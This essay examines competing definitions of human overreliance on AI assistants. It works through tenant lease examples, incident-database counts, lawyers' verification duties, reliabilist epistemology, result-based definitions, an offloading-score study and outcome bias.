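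Warranted trust can come from following a system's reasoning or from observing its behaviour. A good average score is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no task. Users then learn from an explanation that it does well on some kinds of case and badly on others, so they have good reason to trust it on the first kind, though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on being able to recognise the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which few tenants could do for an assistant's answers about leases.

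The theory concerns trust, which is an attitude, so it needs a small extension to cover reliance. The judge who distrusts COMPAS but follows its prediction to shift responsibility has no unwarranted trust, but may still have accepted the prediction without good grounds. It is therefore better to define overreliance in terms of grounds than trust.

### Counting incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues used a definition of this kind to count overreliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. They looked for incidents in which people had relied on an AI system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". Three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each classified 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025, based on their titles and descriptions. All three models classified 147 of the incidents,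 or 11%, as overreliance, and only these were counted. The number per year rose as AI came into wider use, while overreliance made up a sustained share of all reported incidents.

The instructions to the models mixed process with outcome. Some of the listed signs concerned only process, such as following recommendations "blindly", while others required a bad result, such as failing to verify outputs "that turned out to be wrong". The database includes an incident only if something went wrong or nearly did, so the difference hardly matters there. But a tenant who checked nothing and still moved out on the right day would not be in the database. The study therefore can't show how common unwarranted acceptance is, only how often it appears in incident reports.

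The count is also rough. One of the researchers labelled 100 incidents without seeing the models' votes. The researcher and the models each found 37 cases of overreliance, but only 26 were the same. They agreed on 78 of the 100 incidents. After allowing for chance, agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ibrahim and colleagues call this moderate and consider it good enough for describing trends.

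In this sample, the researcher found overreliance in 11 of the 63 incidents that the models had rejected. If the same proportion held for the whole database, the total by the researcher's standard would be about 310 incidents, more than twice the published figure. That estimate is uncertain because the reported numbers are inconsistent. Ibrahim and colleagues say they drew half the sample from incidents the models had labelled as overreliance, which should have given 50 positive cases, not 37. Some of the disagreement may come from the word "adequate", and some from short descriptions that don't mention what anyone checked.

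The same paper contains other definitions. It opens with one that includes accepting incorrect outputs, and later proposes judging reliance by user results. But when discussing measurement, Ibrahim and colleagues say that high reliance with little verification may signal overreliance even when traditional measures look fine, which would cover the tenant in case 2.

### Duties to review

Lawyers work under rules about how they accept AI output. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the rules and guidance that apply in New York's courts. The guidance includes the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), under which the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives "a reasonable basis for relying on its results."

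New York's court system added a policy in March 2026, with a model rule that individual judges can adopt. Where the rule applies, anyone who files a document prepared with AI must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases. By signing, they certify that the review took place. The rule also covers people without lawyers, so a tenant fighting an eviction alone would have the same duty as the landlord's attorney.

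The two phrases from the model rule set slightly different requirements. A careful lawyer who misses an invented case has done the review but hasn't ensured that the filing is free of invented cases. If a lawyer reviews nothing and files twelve citations, the certificate is false even if all twelve are real.

Williams lists several options that the lawyer's duties allow when a full check would be expensive, though some may leave the lawyer liable. The lawyer can turn the task down, do it without AI, or use AI only for the parts that are easy to verify. They can also check everything anyway, or check what they can and accept the remaining risk. They can't rely on the tool without any verification or review.

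These duties all concern process, but when Williams translates them into the language of reliance research, appropriate reliance depends on whether each output is correct. It means "adopting what is correct and rejecting what is incorrect", a formula taken from Schemmer and colleagues. The lawyer who copied twelve real citations unread would satisfy it. In the conclusion, Williams instead defines appropriate reliance as relying on a tool "when evidence supports it" and otherwise verifying its output or declining to use it. That definition would count against the same lawyer, and it fits the duties better. The slip is understandable, because the evidence Williams wants consists of error rates, and calculating them requires marking outputs right or wrong. Those rates can help establish whether a lawyer had good grounds for relying on a tool, but the correctness of a particular output doesn't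 settle whether the lawyer had good grounds for accepting it.

The European Union's AI Act also describes overreliance without requiring the output to be wrong. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The word "automatically" describes how a person relies on the output.

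Article 14 is incomplete as a definition, though, because it gives no measure of how much reliance is too much and concerns awareness rather than conduct. An overseer could know all about automation bias and still approve everything without reading it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard it would be to enforce such an awareness requirement. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

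### Justified belief

According to Alvin Goldman's influential theory of process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply a version of this theory to AI in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. On their account, a person is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task, meaning that it usually gives adequate results on such cases. Since a reliable system is still sometimes wrong, a person can be justified in accepting an output that turns out to be mistaken.

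Evidence of reliability comes in three kinds. The first is how well the system performs, including how it fails. The second is whether it meets the standards of the field, for example by using relevant information and predicting the right thing. The third is the institutional practices around it, such as training, audits and a procedure for telling users about updates. Ferrario and colleagues also treat a person and an AI working together as a single process, so that someone else can be justified in accepting what the two produce.

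Ferrario and colleagues give the example of Jack, a mathematics student who does exercises with a free language model that makes plausible mistakes. Jack asks it for alternative calculations, tries unusual cases and compares its answers with the textbook. Lloyd, who forgot to do the homework, asks Jack for help at the last minute. Lloyd checks nothing, but has some reason to accept the answers because Jack and the model have a record of correcting each other's mistakes. Ferrario and colleagues still rate the pair's overall reliability as low, since nobody has tested or endorsed the model for this work. The example shows that good grounds, though modest in Lloyd's case, can rest on someone else's checking.

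The theory has the awkward consequence that, in case 2, the tenant was justified in accepting the assistant's answer if the assistant is in fact reliable on leases, even if the tenant had no idea how reliable it is. Under Jacovi and colleagues' test, the tenant's trust is unwarranted if it comes only from the fluent prose. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour made a similar objection to reliabilism, using the example of a man who is reliably clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. BonJour argued that the man's beliefs would be irrational however often they turned out to be true.

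Ferrario and colleagues reply that others have rebutted the classic criticisms, and they want institutions to document the evidence of reliability so that people can examine it. That would narrow the gap in practice. But if overreliance is a fault in how somebody accepted an output, reliability they knew nothing about is a poor defence, because it doesn't explain why the tenant accepted the answer, even though it explains why the answer was right.

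### Three standards for good grounds

These sources suggest at least three standards for deciding whether someone had good enough grounds. The strictest requires the person to check the particular output. By this standard, the tenant in case 2 overrelied because they made no check. The standard is simple, but it has to specify what counts as a check. Rereading the assistant's reply can't reveal that it has the wrong notice period. Williams points out that even a lawyer who verifies every citation in a draft won't discover a relevant case the draft left out, because finding it means redoing the research.

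Software can do only part of the checking. Williams describes a test by Liu and colleagues (2026) of systems that look for errors in legal citations. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably detected nonexistent cases, but not misrepresentations of real ones. A check gives good grounds for ruling out only the kinds of error it can detect.

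The second standard is a known track record on tasks of this kind. The description of case 2 doesn't mention one. If the tenant had seen good test results for the assistant on leases, or had compared many of its answers with the documents, accepting another answer unchecked could be reasonable. But the record has to match the task. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from a large set of long ones, a use the lawyer has almost no experience with.

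The third standard is care in proportion to the stakes. In its simplest form, the expected benefit of a check is

benefit = chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × cost of acting on the error

and a person should check if this exceeds the cost of checking.

With the figures used earlier for strategy grading, spending a minute reading the clause had a benefit of about £40, so accepting the answer unchecked was overreliance. If the assistant were wrong about only one lease in 10,000 and reading the clause caught four in five of those errors, the benefit would fall to 8p, and most people would sensibly spend the minute on something else.

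What the tenant in case 2 knows about the assistant therefore affects the verdict under two of the three standards:

| Standard | Knows nothing of its record | Knows it is right on 95% of leases | Knows it is right on 99.99% of leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check of this output | Overreliance | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| A known track record | Overreliance | Depends on the accuracy required | Not overreliance |
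| Care in proportion to the stakes | Overreliance | Overreliance | Not overreliance |

The verdicts for case 4 are the same throughout, because that tenant had the same grounds and merely got a different answer.

The third standard is the most convincing of the three, partly because it includes the other two. The track record gives the chance of an error, and the quality of the check determines how many errors it would catch. But the third standard can require more than a simple check. If a wrong notice period would cost the tenant £20,000 because they were about to commit to buying a house, reading the clause might not be enough. Emailing the landlord to confirm the period would take almost no effort, so by this standard even the careful tenant in case 3 might have overrelied by not doing so.

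### Is "good grounds" too vague?

Critics can object that this definition relies on words like "adequate" and "reasonable" without specifying what they require. Researchers who use the usual definition can check answers against a key, but two researchers looking for unwarranted acceptance may watch the same recording and disagree about whether it occurred. Without a standard for what counts as good grounds, the definition means little more than that people overrely when they rely more than they should.

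Vague standards can still decide many cases. In the table, all three agree about a tenant who knows nothing of the assistant's record, which is probably the most common situation. The standard can also be quite exact for particular tasks. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes over-relying as "accepting outputs uncritically". It says students should verify every reference that a general-purpose model generates, because models often invent references, but shouldn't spend the same effort on every task. Someone marking a student's work by that rule can identify exactly which references the student failed to check.

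Williams makes the objection harder to answer in law. Courts and bar associations tell lawyers to match their checking to the tool and the task, but hardly anyone has measured how often particular tools fail at particular legal tasks. Williams argues that institutions fill this gap with checklists, training and written policies, which look diligent but don't show lawyers where the errors are. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a lawyer filed documents containing material invented by AI, despite a firm policy that required independent verification. In Williams's view, the policy didn't specify how much verification that tool and task needed.

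Supporters of the definition should probably concede this point. A standard for process needs to be backed by data about correctness, or it only requires people to follow steps, whether or not those steps are useful.

### Does it condemn sensible trust?

People don't check a pocket calculator by hand, and it would be wrong to call them all overreliant. This objection defeats only the first standard, because a calculator has an excellent track record and checking it would almost never be worth the effort. Ferrario and colleagues similarly argue that a person who simply defers to an AI system that has never made an error on a task can be part of a reliable process, even though the person adds nothing to its accuracy. Raees and Papangelis would call this mere compliance, not appropriate reliance, but they object that the person doesn't judge which answers to accept, not that the person lacks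 grounds for believing them.

Unlike a calculator, an assistant can be changed overnight by the company that runs it, and Williams notes that performance is often unstable even within a single named version. An assistant may therefore become better or worse than its track record suggests. Tests by Dahl and colleagues (2024), which Williams cites, found that general-purpose models answered between 58% and 82% of case-law questions incorrectly, but those models are now several generations old. Someone who relies on a track record needs a way to learn when it no longer applies, so somebody, though not necessarily the user, has to keep testing.

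Some checks also fall between redoing the work and doing nothing. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic examiner, Clarice, who uses a tool to compare the voice in a robbery call with a suspect's. Researchers have validated the tool only for certain conditions, such as sufficiently long recordings and undisguised voices. Clarice checks the recording's quality and looks for artefacts to make sure that the tool's good record applies to her case. A tenant could similarly ask whether their lease is ordinary before trusting an assistant that does well on ordinary leases.

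### Can anyone observe the process?

Even with a clear standard, an observer has to find out what the person did and why. A screen recording might show that the tenant had the lease open for 40 seconds, but not whether they read the right clause or thought about it. Researchers can use behavioural indicators such as clicks and scrolling, but these don't record the person's reasons. A lawyer's signature is no better evidence because, as Williams observes, it certifies that a review took place but not that the review was any good. An observer may also find no trace of what a tenant knew about the assistant's track record.

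This definition has a serious practical disadvantage in a laboratory, where the experimenter has the answer key and can grade correctness in seconds. Outside the laboratory, grading correctness often loses this advantage. Nobody may know whether a legal argument is sound until a court rules on it, but the firm can ask the lawyer on the day of filing which cases they opened and what they compared. It can also ask about filings that later prove to be fine, which a search for errors would miss.

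People who know the firm is collecting such records have a reason to make them look good. A lawyer who has to tick a box beside each case may tick twelve boxes without opening any of the cases. The firm could guard against this by having a colleague occasionally look up a few of the citations. An invented case with a tick beside it would be strong evidence that the lawyer hadn't checked it, but a real case with a tick wouldn't show whether the lawyer had.

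## Overreliance judged by what happens to the user

A user can have good grounds for accepting an assistant's correct answer and still end up worse off. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a letter about a broken boiler. The letter describes the landlord's duties accurately, and the tenant checks each one before sending it. But it reads like a threat, and the landlord, who would have sent a plumber after a friendly phone call, decides not to renew the lease. Nothing in the letter was false, so this isn't overreliance by the usual definition.

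Ibrahim and colleagues propose paying less attention to outputs and more to user results. They suggest asking whether the user achieved their goal, for example, and whether the user's well-being held up. For a given task, their definitions work like this:

| | User gets the desired result | User doesn't get it |
|---|---|---|
| **User relies on the AI** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **User doesn't rely on it** | (no name) | Underreliance, if only relying would have brought the result |

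One reason for judging overreliance by what happens to the user is that the outcome can still be examined when long conversations or partly correct text make a single acceptance hard to grade. People also use the same assistant for looking up facts and for tasks with no answer key, such as writing stories or getting advice about careers or relationships. Finally, some consequences, such as a gradual loss of skill, take years to appear.

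Ibrahim and colleagues accept that correctness works as a test for factual questions. Their own definition can lead to the same verdicts as the usual one, because they list "getting correct information" as an example of a task. If that is all the tenant in case 4 wants, the wrong notice period is already a failure. If the tenant wants to move out without paying extra rent, there is no verdict until the landlord responds.

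### Failing either way

Under these definitions, a person underrelies on the AI only if relying on it would have brought the desired result. A person overrelies if they rely on the AI and don't get the desired result, whether or not they would have done better without it. Suppose a landlord has gone bankrupt and spent the tenants' deposits. Fifty former tenants use an assistant to write their claims, fifty write their own, and nobody gets any money. All fifty who used the assistant overrelied, even though it made no difference to the result. None of the others underrelied, because the assistant couldn't have helped them.

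This may be a slip. When Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code, they add that such programmers defer to the AI even if they have the expertise to act differently. That suggests the programmer could have done better. A repaired definition would make the comparison explicit:

overreliance = relying on the AI and not getting the desired result, when not relying would have brought it

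The revised definition follows a common account of harm, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes: a decision harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) uses a similar comparison to score a clinician's decisions about cancer. If the clinician would have made the same decision alone, the score is 0, even if the decision was wrong. A cancer found only because of the AI scores 5. A cancer missed only because of the AI scores −30, partly because reviewers would later ask how the clinician could have missed it. The numbers are only illustrative, but the original definition of overreliance has no equivalent of the zero score for decisions the AI didn't change.

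Leaving out the comparison matters most when people would do badly alone. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated people who could work alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. Overreliance, measured by unchecked use of faulty answers, was highest (0.280) when people had a poor AI and hard tasks. But regret, the payoff lost by not making the best available choice, was a moderate 0.167 in that case, because working alone would have gone badly too. With a good AI on hard tasks, overreliance was only 0.119 but regret reached 0.441.

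For the lease cases, suppose that the tenant wants to avoid extra rent and the landlord charges for any missing notice.

| Case | Original definition | Repaired definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the clause, answer right | Appropriate reliance | Not overreliance |
| 2. Checked nothing, answer right | Appropriate reliance | Not overreliance |
| 3. Read the clause, hidden amendment | Overreliance | Not overreliance, because the clause alone would have misled the tenant too |
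| 4. Checked nothing, answer wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance if the tenant would otherwise have read the lease |

If the landlord in case 4 has a new occupant waiting and charges nothing, the tenant hasn't overrelied by either version.

The repaired definition is fairer but harder to apply, because somebody has to work out what would have happened if the user hadn't relied on the assistant. Relative self-reliance (RSR) uses the person's first answer for this, but a first guess at the notice period wouldn't show how the landlord would have reacted to it. The verdict also depends on what the user would have done instead. The tenant in case 4 might have read the lease, asked a friend, paid a lawyer or guessed.

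Nor can one always avoid the problem by comparing the options in pairs. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A, and C less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. Something similar can happen with sources of advice. Imagine three tenants whose results, from best to worst, would be:

- assistant, friend, lawyer
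- friend, lawyer, assistant
- lawyer, assistant, friend

Two of the three do better with the assistant than with the friend, two do better with the friend than with the lawyer, and two do better with the lawyer than with the assistant. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utility, the average value of each option's results, which always gives a consistent ranking. But this means judging people by an option's average results instead of by what happened to them, which is close to strategy-graded reliance.

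### Three definitions in one paper

Ibrahim and colleagues don't use the result-based definition throughout their paper. They introduce overreliance as relying on language models "beyond their warranted capabilities", and when they label incidents they look for reliance without adequate verification. These three standards can conflict:

| Example | Beyond the AI's capabilities? | Without adequate verification? | Desired result missed? |
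|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer accepts code from an assistant that is poor at security and never tests it. The website works, and nobody attacks it. | Yes | Yes | No |
| An applicant has an assistant polish a cover letter, which it does well, and checks every line. Another candidate gets the job. | No | No | Yes |
| An importer has an assistant translate a contract, which it does well, and signs without any review. The translation is accurate. | No | Yes | No |

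Each standard could be useful, since capabilities help explain why reliance goes wrong, observers can look for verification, and results show whether the user suffered. But Ibrahim and colleagues call all three overreliance, so a researcher who cites their definition needs to specify which one. They also write that existing definitions agree that overreliance produces "measurable failures in judgment or oversight". That description fits the verification standard better than the result-based one, because the programmer who never tests the code has failed at oversight whether or not anyone attacks it.

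### Overreliance and overdependence

The paper also distinguishes overreliance from overdependence. Overreliance means giving up one's own judgement in favour of an AI's output, which can happen in a single exchange. Overdependence develops with extended use, as a person uses AI more often than necessary and lets it replace their own judgement, learning and autonomy. For example, a doctor who follows one wrong diagnosis from an AI has overrelied on it, while a doctor who can no longer diagnose without AI is overdependent, even if the system they use has never been wrong.

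*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a severe form of overreliance in real conversations with a chatbot. Some users consulted it compulsively about medicine, law, parenting and work, and asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first." Either answer would have been fine, so counting the errors users accepted would not detect the problem.

"More often than necessary" is a strict test, though, because a tool that merely saves time is seldom necessary. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses "dependence" to mean routine use of a helpful technology and doesn't treat it as a problem in itself. Most of the 119 software practitioners surveyed described this kind of dependence. Some turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues but still verified its output. What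 such people are losing, rather than how often they use the model, seems to determine whether they are overdependent.

Researchers can also study this kind of loss separately from the behaviour that leads to it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had with the companion chatbots Character.AI and Replika. They defined emotional overreliance by how people relied on the chatbots, for instance compulsively or to the exclusion of other people, and recorded relational harm separately. Behaviours related to emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of conversations, and observable harm in 10.5%. The second figure could be too low, since some harm may never have come up in the chat. Keeping harm out of the definition lets researchers ask how often overreliance leads to harm, whereas under a result-based definition the answer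 is always 100%.

### The Offloading Score

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also measure reliance and results separately, then combine them to define overreliance. They hired 40 freelance developers to build small web applications, such as a recipe finder or a timer that reminds people to take breaks, using any AI tools they liked. Half the developers had one hour and half had four.

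Software recorded keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and a language model turned each recording into a list of steps. A model then replaced every step that involved AI with the steps an average person would have needed without it. In one case, accepting the AI's changes to make a page fit phone screens became nine steps, including finding the right files, editing them and testing the page at different sizes. The score is the share of steps saved:

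offloading score = (m − n) / m

Here *n* is the number of steps the developer took and *m* is the number in the imagined version without AI. If a developer took 150 steps and the version without AI has 250, the score is 0.4. Developers given one hour averaged 0.451, and those given four hours averaged 0.308 (p = 0.018). Padmakumar and colleagues had expected this because earlier research found that people rely more on tools when short of time.

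The offloading score alone doesn't show how much reliance is too much, so the researchers judged that by whether developers understood what they had built. Each developer answered ten questions about their own program, such as how it stored past sessions, and a language model graded the answers against the code. The researchers counted an average below 0.33, the mark for a partially correct answer, as too little understanding. They then looked for the offloading score above which developers tended to fall below that mark, and treated higher scores as overreliance. With such a threshold, one could flag overreliance in new users without testing their recall.

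The data give little support for this threshold. The correlation between the offloading score and adequate recall was −0.145, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. The strongest correlation among the other measures of reliance was −0.101. With 40 people, correlations this small are hard to tell from zero, let alone from each other.

Padmakumar and colleagues found a stronger correlation, −0.440, after leaving out 11 developers who had relied on AI moderately or heavily and still remembered their programs well. But removing people who relied heavily and remembered well is bound to make heavy reliance look worse for memory. The researchers do have a reason to treat this group separately, since five of the 11 had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning with it back and forth. They conclude that high reliance can be appropriate when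 people use AI to learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, similarly links weaker learning to AI help that replaces people's own reasoning, not to AI use itself. Still, fewer than half of the 11 described using AI for features they didn't know how to build, and anyone applying the threshold to new users would need to know in advance which of them were learning.

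The study also lacks the comparison missing from Ibrahim and colleagues' definition. The researchers estimated how each step would have gone without AI, but not how well the developer would have understood the finished program. A developer who writes code by hand in a hurry may also remember little of it, or may never finish the program.

Randomised trials can make this comparison for groups. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the group without AI. This is good evidence that AI use reduced understanding on average, though it can't show which participants would have done better without AI.

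### Which result, and when

Many of the developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial probably overrelied on AI if they wanted to learn the library. If they only wanted a finished program, the quiz is irrelevant, and AI neither helped nor hindered them much. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance.

Whether reliance counts as overreliance also depends on when the user's results are measured. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* describes an experiment in which students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students working alone but scored 17% worse on a later test. Their reliance was appropriate if judged by the practice session but was overreliance if judged by the test. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had worked alone.

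Effects on well-being can change over time in either direction. In the trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed their health, careers or relationships, and about 75% of them later reported following its advice. Their well-being was at first lower than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI designed to seek a relationship with the user lifted people's mood at first, but this benefit faded over repeated sessions, and the AI brought no lasting improvement in their psychological or social health.

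Waiting longer to measure the result captures more of the harm that correctness misses, but it also gives unrelated events more time to affect that result. A tenant who moves out on time may lose the deposit months later because the landlord goes bankrupt. In a large trial, such events should be about equally common in both groups, so a difference between the groups can still show the AI's effect. Judging one tenant's case is much harder. Someone would have to choose which result counts, when to measure it and what alternative to compare it with, preferably before knowing the outcome.

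## How the definitions deal with luck and uncertainty

In the lease example, the tenants in cases 1 and 3 did exactly the same thing, as did the tenants in cases 2 and 4. Within each pair, one tenant got a right answer and the other a wrong one purely by luck. Comparing the two verdicts a definition gives for each pair therefore shows how much its verdicts depend on luck.

Where the cases leave details open, the table assumes that each tenant would have answered "60 days" before seeing the assistant's answer and knew nothing about the assistant's record. Each tenant also wanted to avoid the extra rent that the landlord charges for too little notice. The table further assumes that the assistant is right about 95% of leases and that a tenant who reads the clause is right about 99%. Strategy grading compares using the assistant with reading the clause, not with guessing.

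| | Accepting incorrect output | Giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | Following the AI when it is not expected to do better | Accepting without good grounds | Relying on the AI and missing the desired result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** read the clause, answer right | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Case 2:** checked nothing, answer right | No | No | Overreliance | Overreliance | No |
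| **Case 3:** read the clause, hidden amendment | Overreliance | No | No | No | Overreliance in the original version, not in the repaired one |
| **Case 4:** checked nothing, answer wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance | Overreliance | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| **What a judge must know** | The right answer | The right answer and the user's first answer | How accurate the AI and the user are on such questions | What the user checked and knew | What the user wanted and got, and for the repaired version, what would have happened otherwise |
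| **When a judge can know it** | Once the right answer is available | Once the right answer is available, if the user answered first | Before the user accepts | As soon as the user accepts | After the result, perhaps months later |
| **One act or a pattern** | Either | One act, though the ratios need many | One act for Fok and Weld, a pattern for Guo and colleagues | Either | One act, though estimating the alternative often takes a group |

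### Why cases 2 and 3 divide the definitions

In case 2, the tenant checked nothing and the answer was right. Three of the definitions require something to have gone wrong, either with the answer or with the tenant's plans, so the tenant did not overrely by those definitions. The tenant did overrely under the good-grounds definition, and also under strategy grading, because they used the less accurate of two methods. If a new version of the assistant were right about 99.9% of leases, an informed observer applying strategy grading would no longer call this overreliance, even if the tenant had never heard of the new version. Under the good-grounds definition, if good grounds require a known track record, the improvement makes no difference until the tenant learns of it.

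In case 3, the tenant read the clause but could not have seen the amendment. Under strategy grading and the good-grounds definition, the tenant did not overrely, because reading the clause was a sensible method. Schemmer and colleagues' definition and the repaired result-based one give the same result, but only because the tenant would have got the answer wrong anyway. Under those two, someone with the same incomplete lease who guessed 60 days without opening it would not have overrelied either.

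### Two kinds of luck

One kind of luck is whether the output happens to be wrong. This is all that separates cases 2 and 4.

Another factor is whether the person could have noticed the error. If the assistant had told the tenant in case 3 that the lease required 30 days, reading the clause would have exposed the mistake. The same care could not have revealed the missing amendment.

Fok and Weld describe a range of tasks that differ in how easily a person can detect the AI's errors. In some, the errors are random, so nothing about a particular case hints at a mistake. In others, such as tracing a path through a maze, the answer is easy to check. Even then, the check can only confirm an answer, because a path that runs through a wall doesn't show that the maze has no way out. Fok and Weld think explanations seldom expose an error clearly, because an AI can reach a wrong answer for a plausible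 reason. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a careful person may then reject the answer, which the usual definition counts as underreliance.

Averaging over many trials removes most of the luck in how often the assistant is wrong. If an assistant is 95% accurate, someone who accepts all its answers to 1,000 questions will usually accept between 36 and 64 errors. An experimenter can remove this luck completely by showing every participant the same right and wrong answers.

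Luck in whether errors are noticeable doesn't average out so easily, because it tends to stay the same from one question to the next. Suppose two equally careful letting agents each check 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. One has complete leases, so checking reveals 40 of the errors and the agent accepts 10. The other's office files amendments separately, so checking reveals only 10 and the agent accepts 40. After 10,000 answers each, they would have accepted about 100 and 400 errors. Checking more answers would give a more precise estimate of the difference between their error rates but wouldn't reduce it. The difference would average out if both agents received a random mixture of complete and incomplete leases, but most people keep working with the same files.

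Experiments have the same problem when the researcher picks the errors that every participant sees. If those errors are easy to spot, overreliance by the usual definition will look low no matter how many people take part. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures don't show how many of the remaining errors a more careful participant would have caught.

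### One thousand questions

A larger example shows how each definition applies when an assistant improves. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of 1,000 questions correctly. Tom checks nothing and accepts all 50 errors. Ruth checks every answer, catches 80% of the errors and accepts the other 10. The 80% rate is generous, since she would accept 30 errors if she caught them only as often as the participants just mentioned.

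The company then releases a version that is right on 99.9% of the questions, and Tom accepts its one error. The number of errors he accepts has fallen from 50 to 1, but he still accepts 100% of the errors and still accepts 1,000 answers without checking any.

Suppose also that Tom's own first answers are right 60% of the time, and that he would be right 99% of the time if he looked each answer up. Whether his overreliance has fallen depends on the definition:

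| Definition | At 95% accuracy | At 99.9% accuracy | Has Tom's overreliance fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting incorrect output, by number | 50 | 1 | Yes |
| Accepting incorrect output, as a share of errors | 100% | 100% | No |
| Giving up a right answer for a wrong one | About 30 | 1 or 0 | By number, yes; the rate stays at 100% or can't be calculated |
| Following the AI when it is not expected to do better than looking it up | 1,000 | 0 | Yes, completely |
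| Accepting without good grounds, if every answer needs a check | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| Accepting without good grounds, if care should match the stakes | 1,000, if mistakes are costly enough | 1,000 or 0 | Depends on the stakes and on what Tom knows |
| Relying on the AI and missing the desired result | Up to 50 because of errors | Up to 1 because of errors | Yes, if the errors mattered |

Relative self-reliance (RSR), the rate for giving up right answers, leaves out questions that the person first got wrong, so it may be impossible to calculate. If Tom's first answer to the one remaining question was also wrong, RSR is zero divided by zero.

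The count changes the most under strategy grading, from 1,000 cases to none, although Tom has done nothing differently. It also changes abruptly, since Tom would overrely on every question if the assistant were right 98.9% of the time and on none if it were right 99.1% of the time. The loss in performance, which Guo and colleagues measure, changes more gradually. Tom's choice loses him 40 right answers when the assistant is 95% accurate, but only one when it is 98.9% accurate.

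If care should match the stakes, the improvement matters because each check is now less likely to catch an error. Ruth makes 25 checks for every error she catches in the old version, but about 1,250 in the new one. If a check costs £1 of her time, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than £25 with the old version, or about £1,250 with the new one. So if a mistake would cost £500, Tom was overrelying before but isn't now, provided he has heard about the improvement.

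Under a definition based on user results, the improvement helps only if the errors kept Tom from his goals. If he used the assistant to settle pub arguments, even 50 errors may have done him no harm. But if the one remaining error is about his pension, it could do him more harm than the earlier 50 combined.

Luck also matters more again in the new version, because one error per 1,000 questions is only an average. In any set of 1,000, the assistant has about a 37% chance of making no errors and a 26% chance of making two or more, so Tom's count can easily vary from zero to two while his behaviour stays the same. A researcher would need about 50,000 questions to see 50 errors again.

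*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* objects that measures based on outcomes can't distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". This objection is a little too strong for the old version, where Tom accepting 50 errors and Ruth accepting 10 would be a fair sign that they work differently. With the new version, Tom accepts one error on average and Ruth accepts 0.2, so a researcher would struggle to tell them apart.

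Ruth's catch rate may not stay at 80% either. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as models improve, because the outputs look more convincing. If they are right, better models will make fewer errors, but users will depend more on luck to notice the ones that remain.

### Outcome bias

People tend to judge a decision by its outcome even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed this in five experiments. In one, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that forced him to stop working. Surgery would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor chose surgery. The students' average rating of that decision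 was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. One was unsure, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

The clearest test used playing cards. A fellow student chose which of two decks to draw from, and a red card won money. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and nobody knew what was in the other. The student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the even one. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, since a red card suggests that the unknown deck has many red cards. Yet the participants trusted the student more after wins than after losses. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

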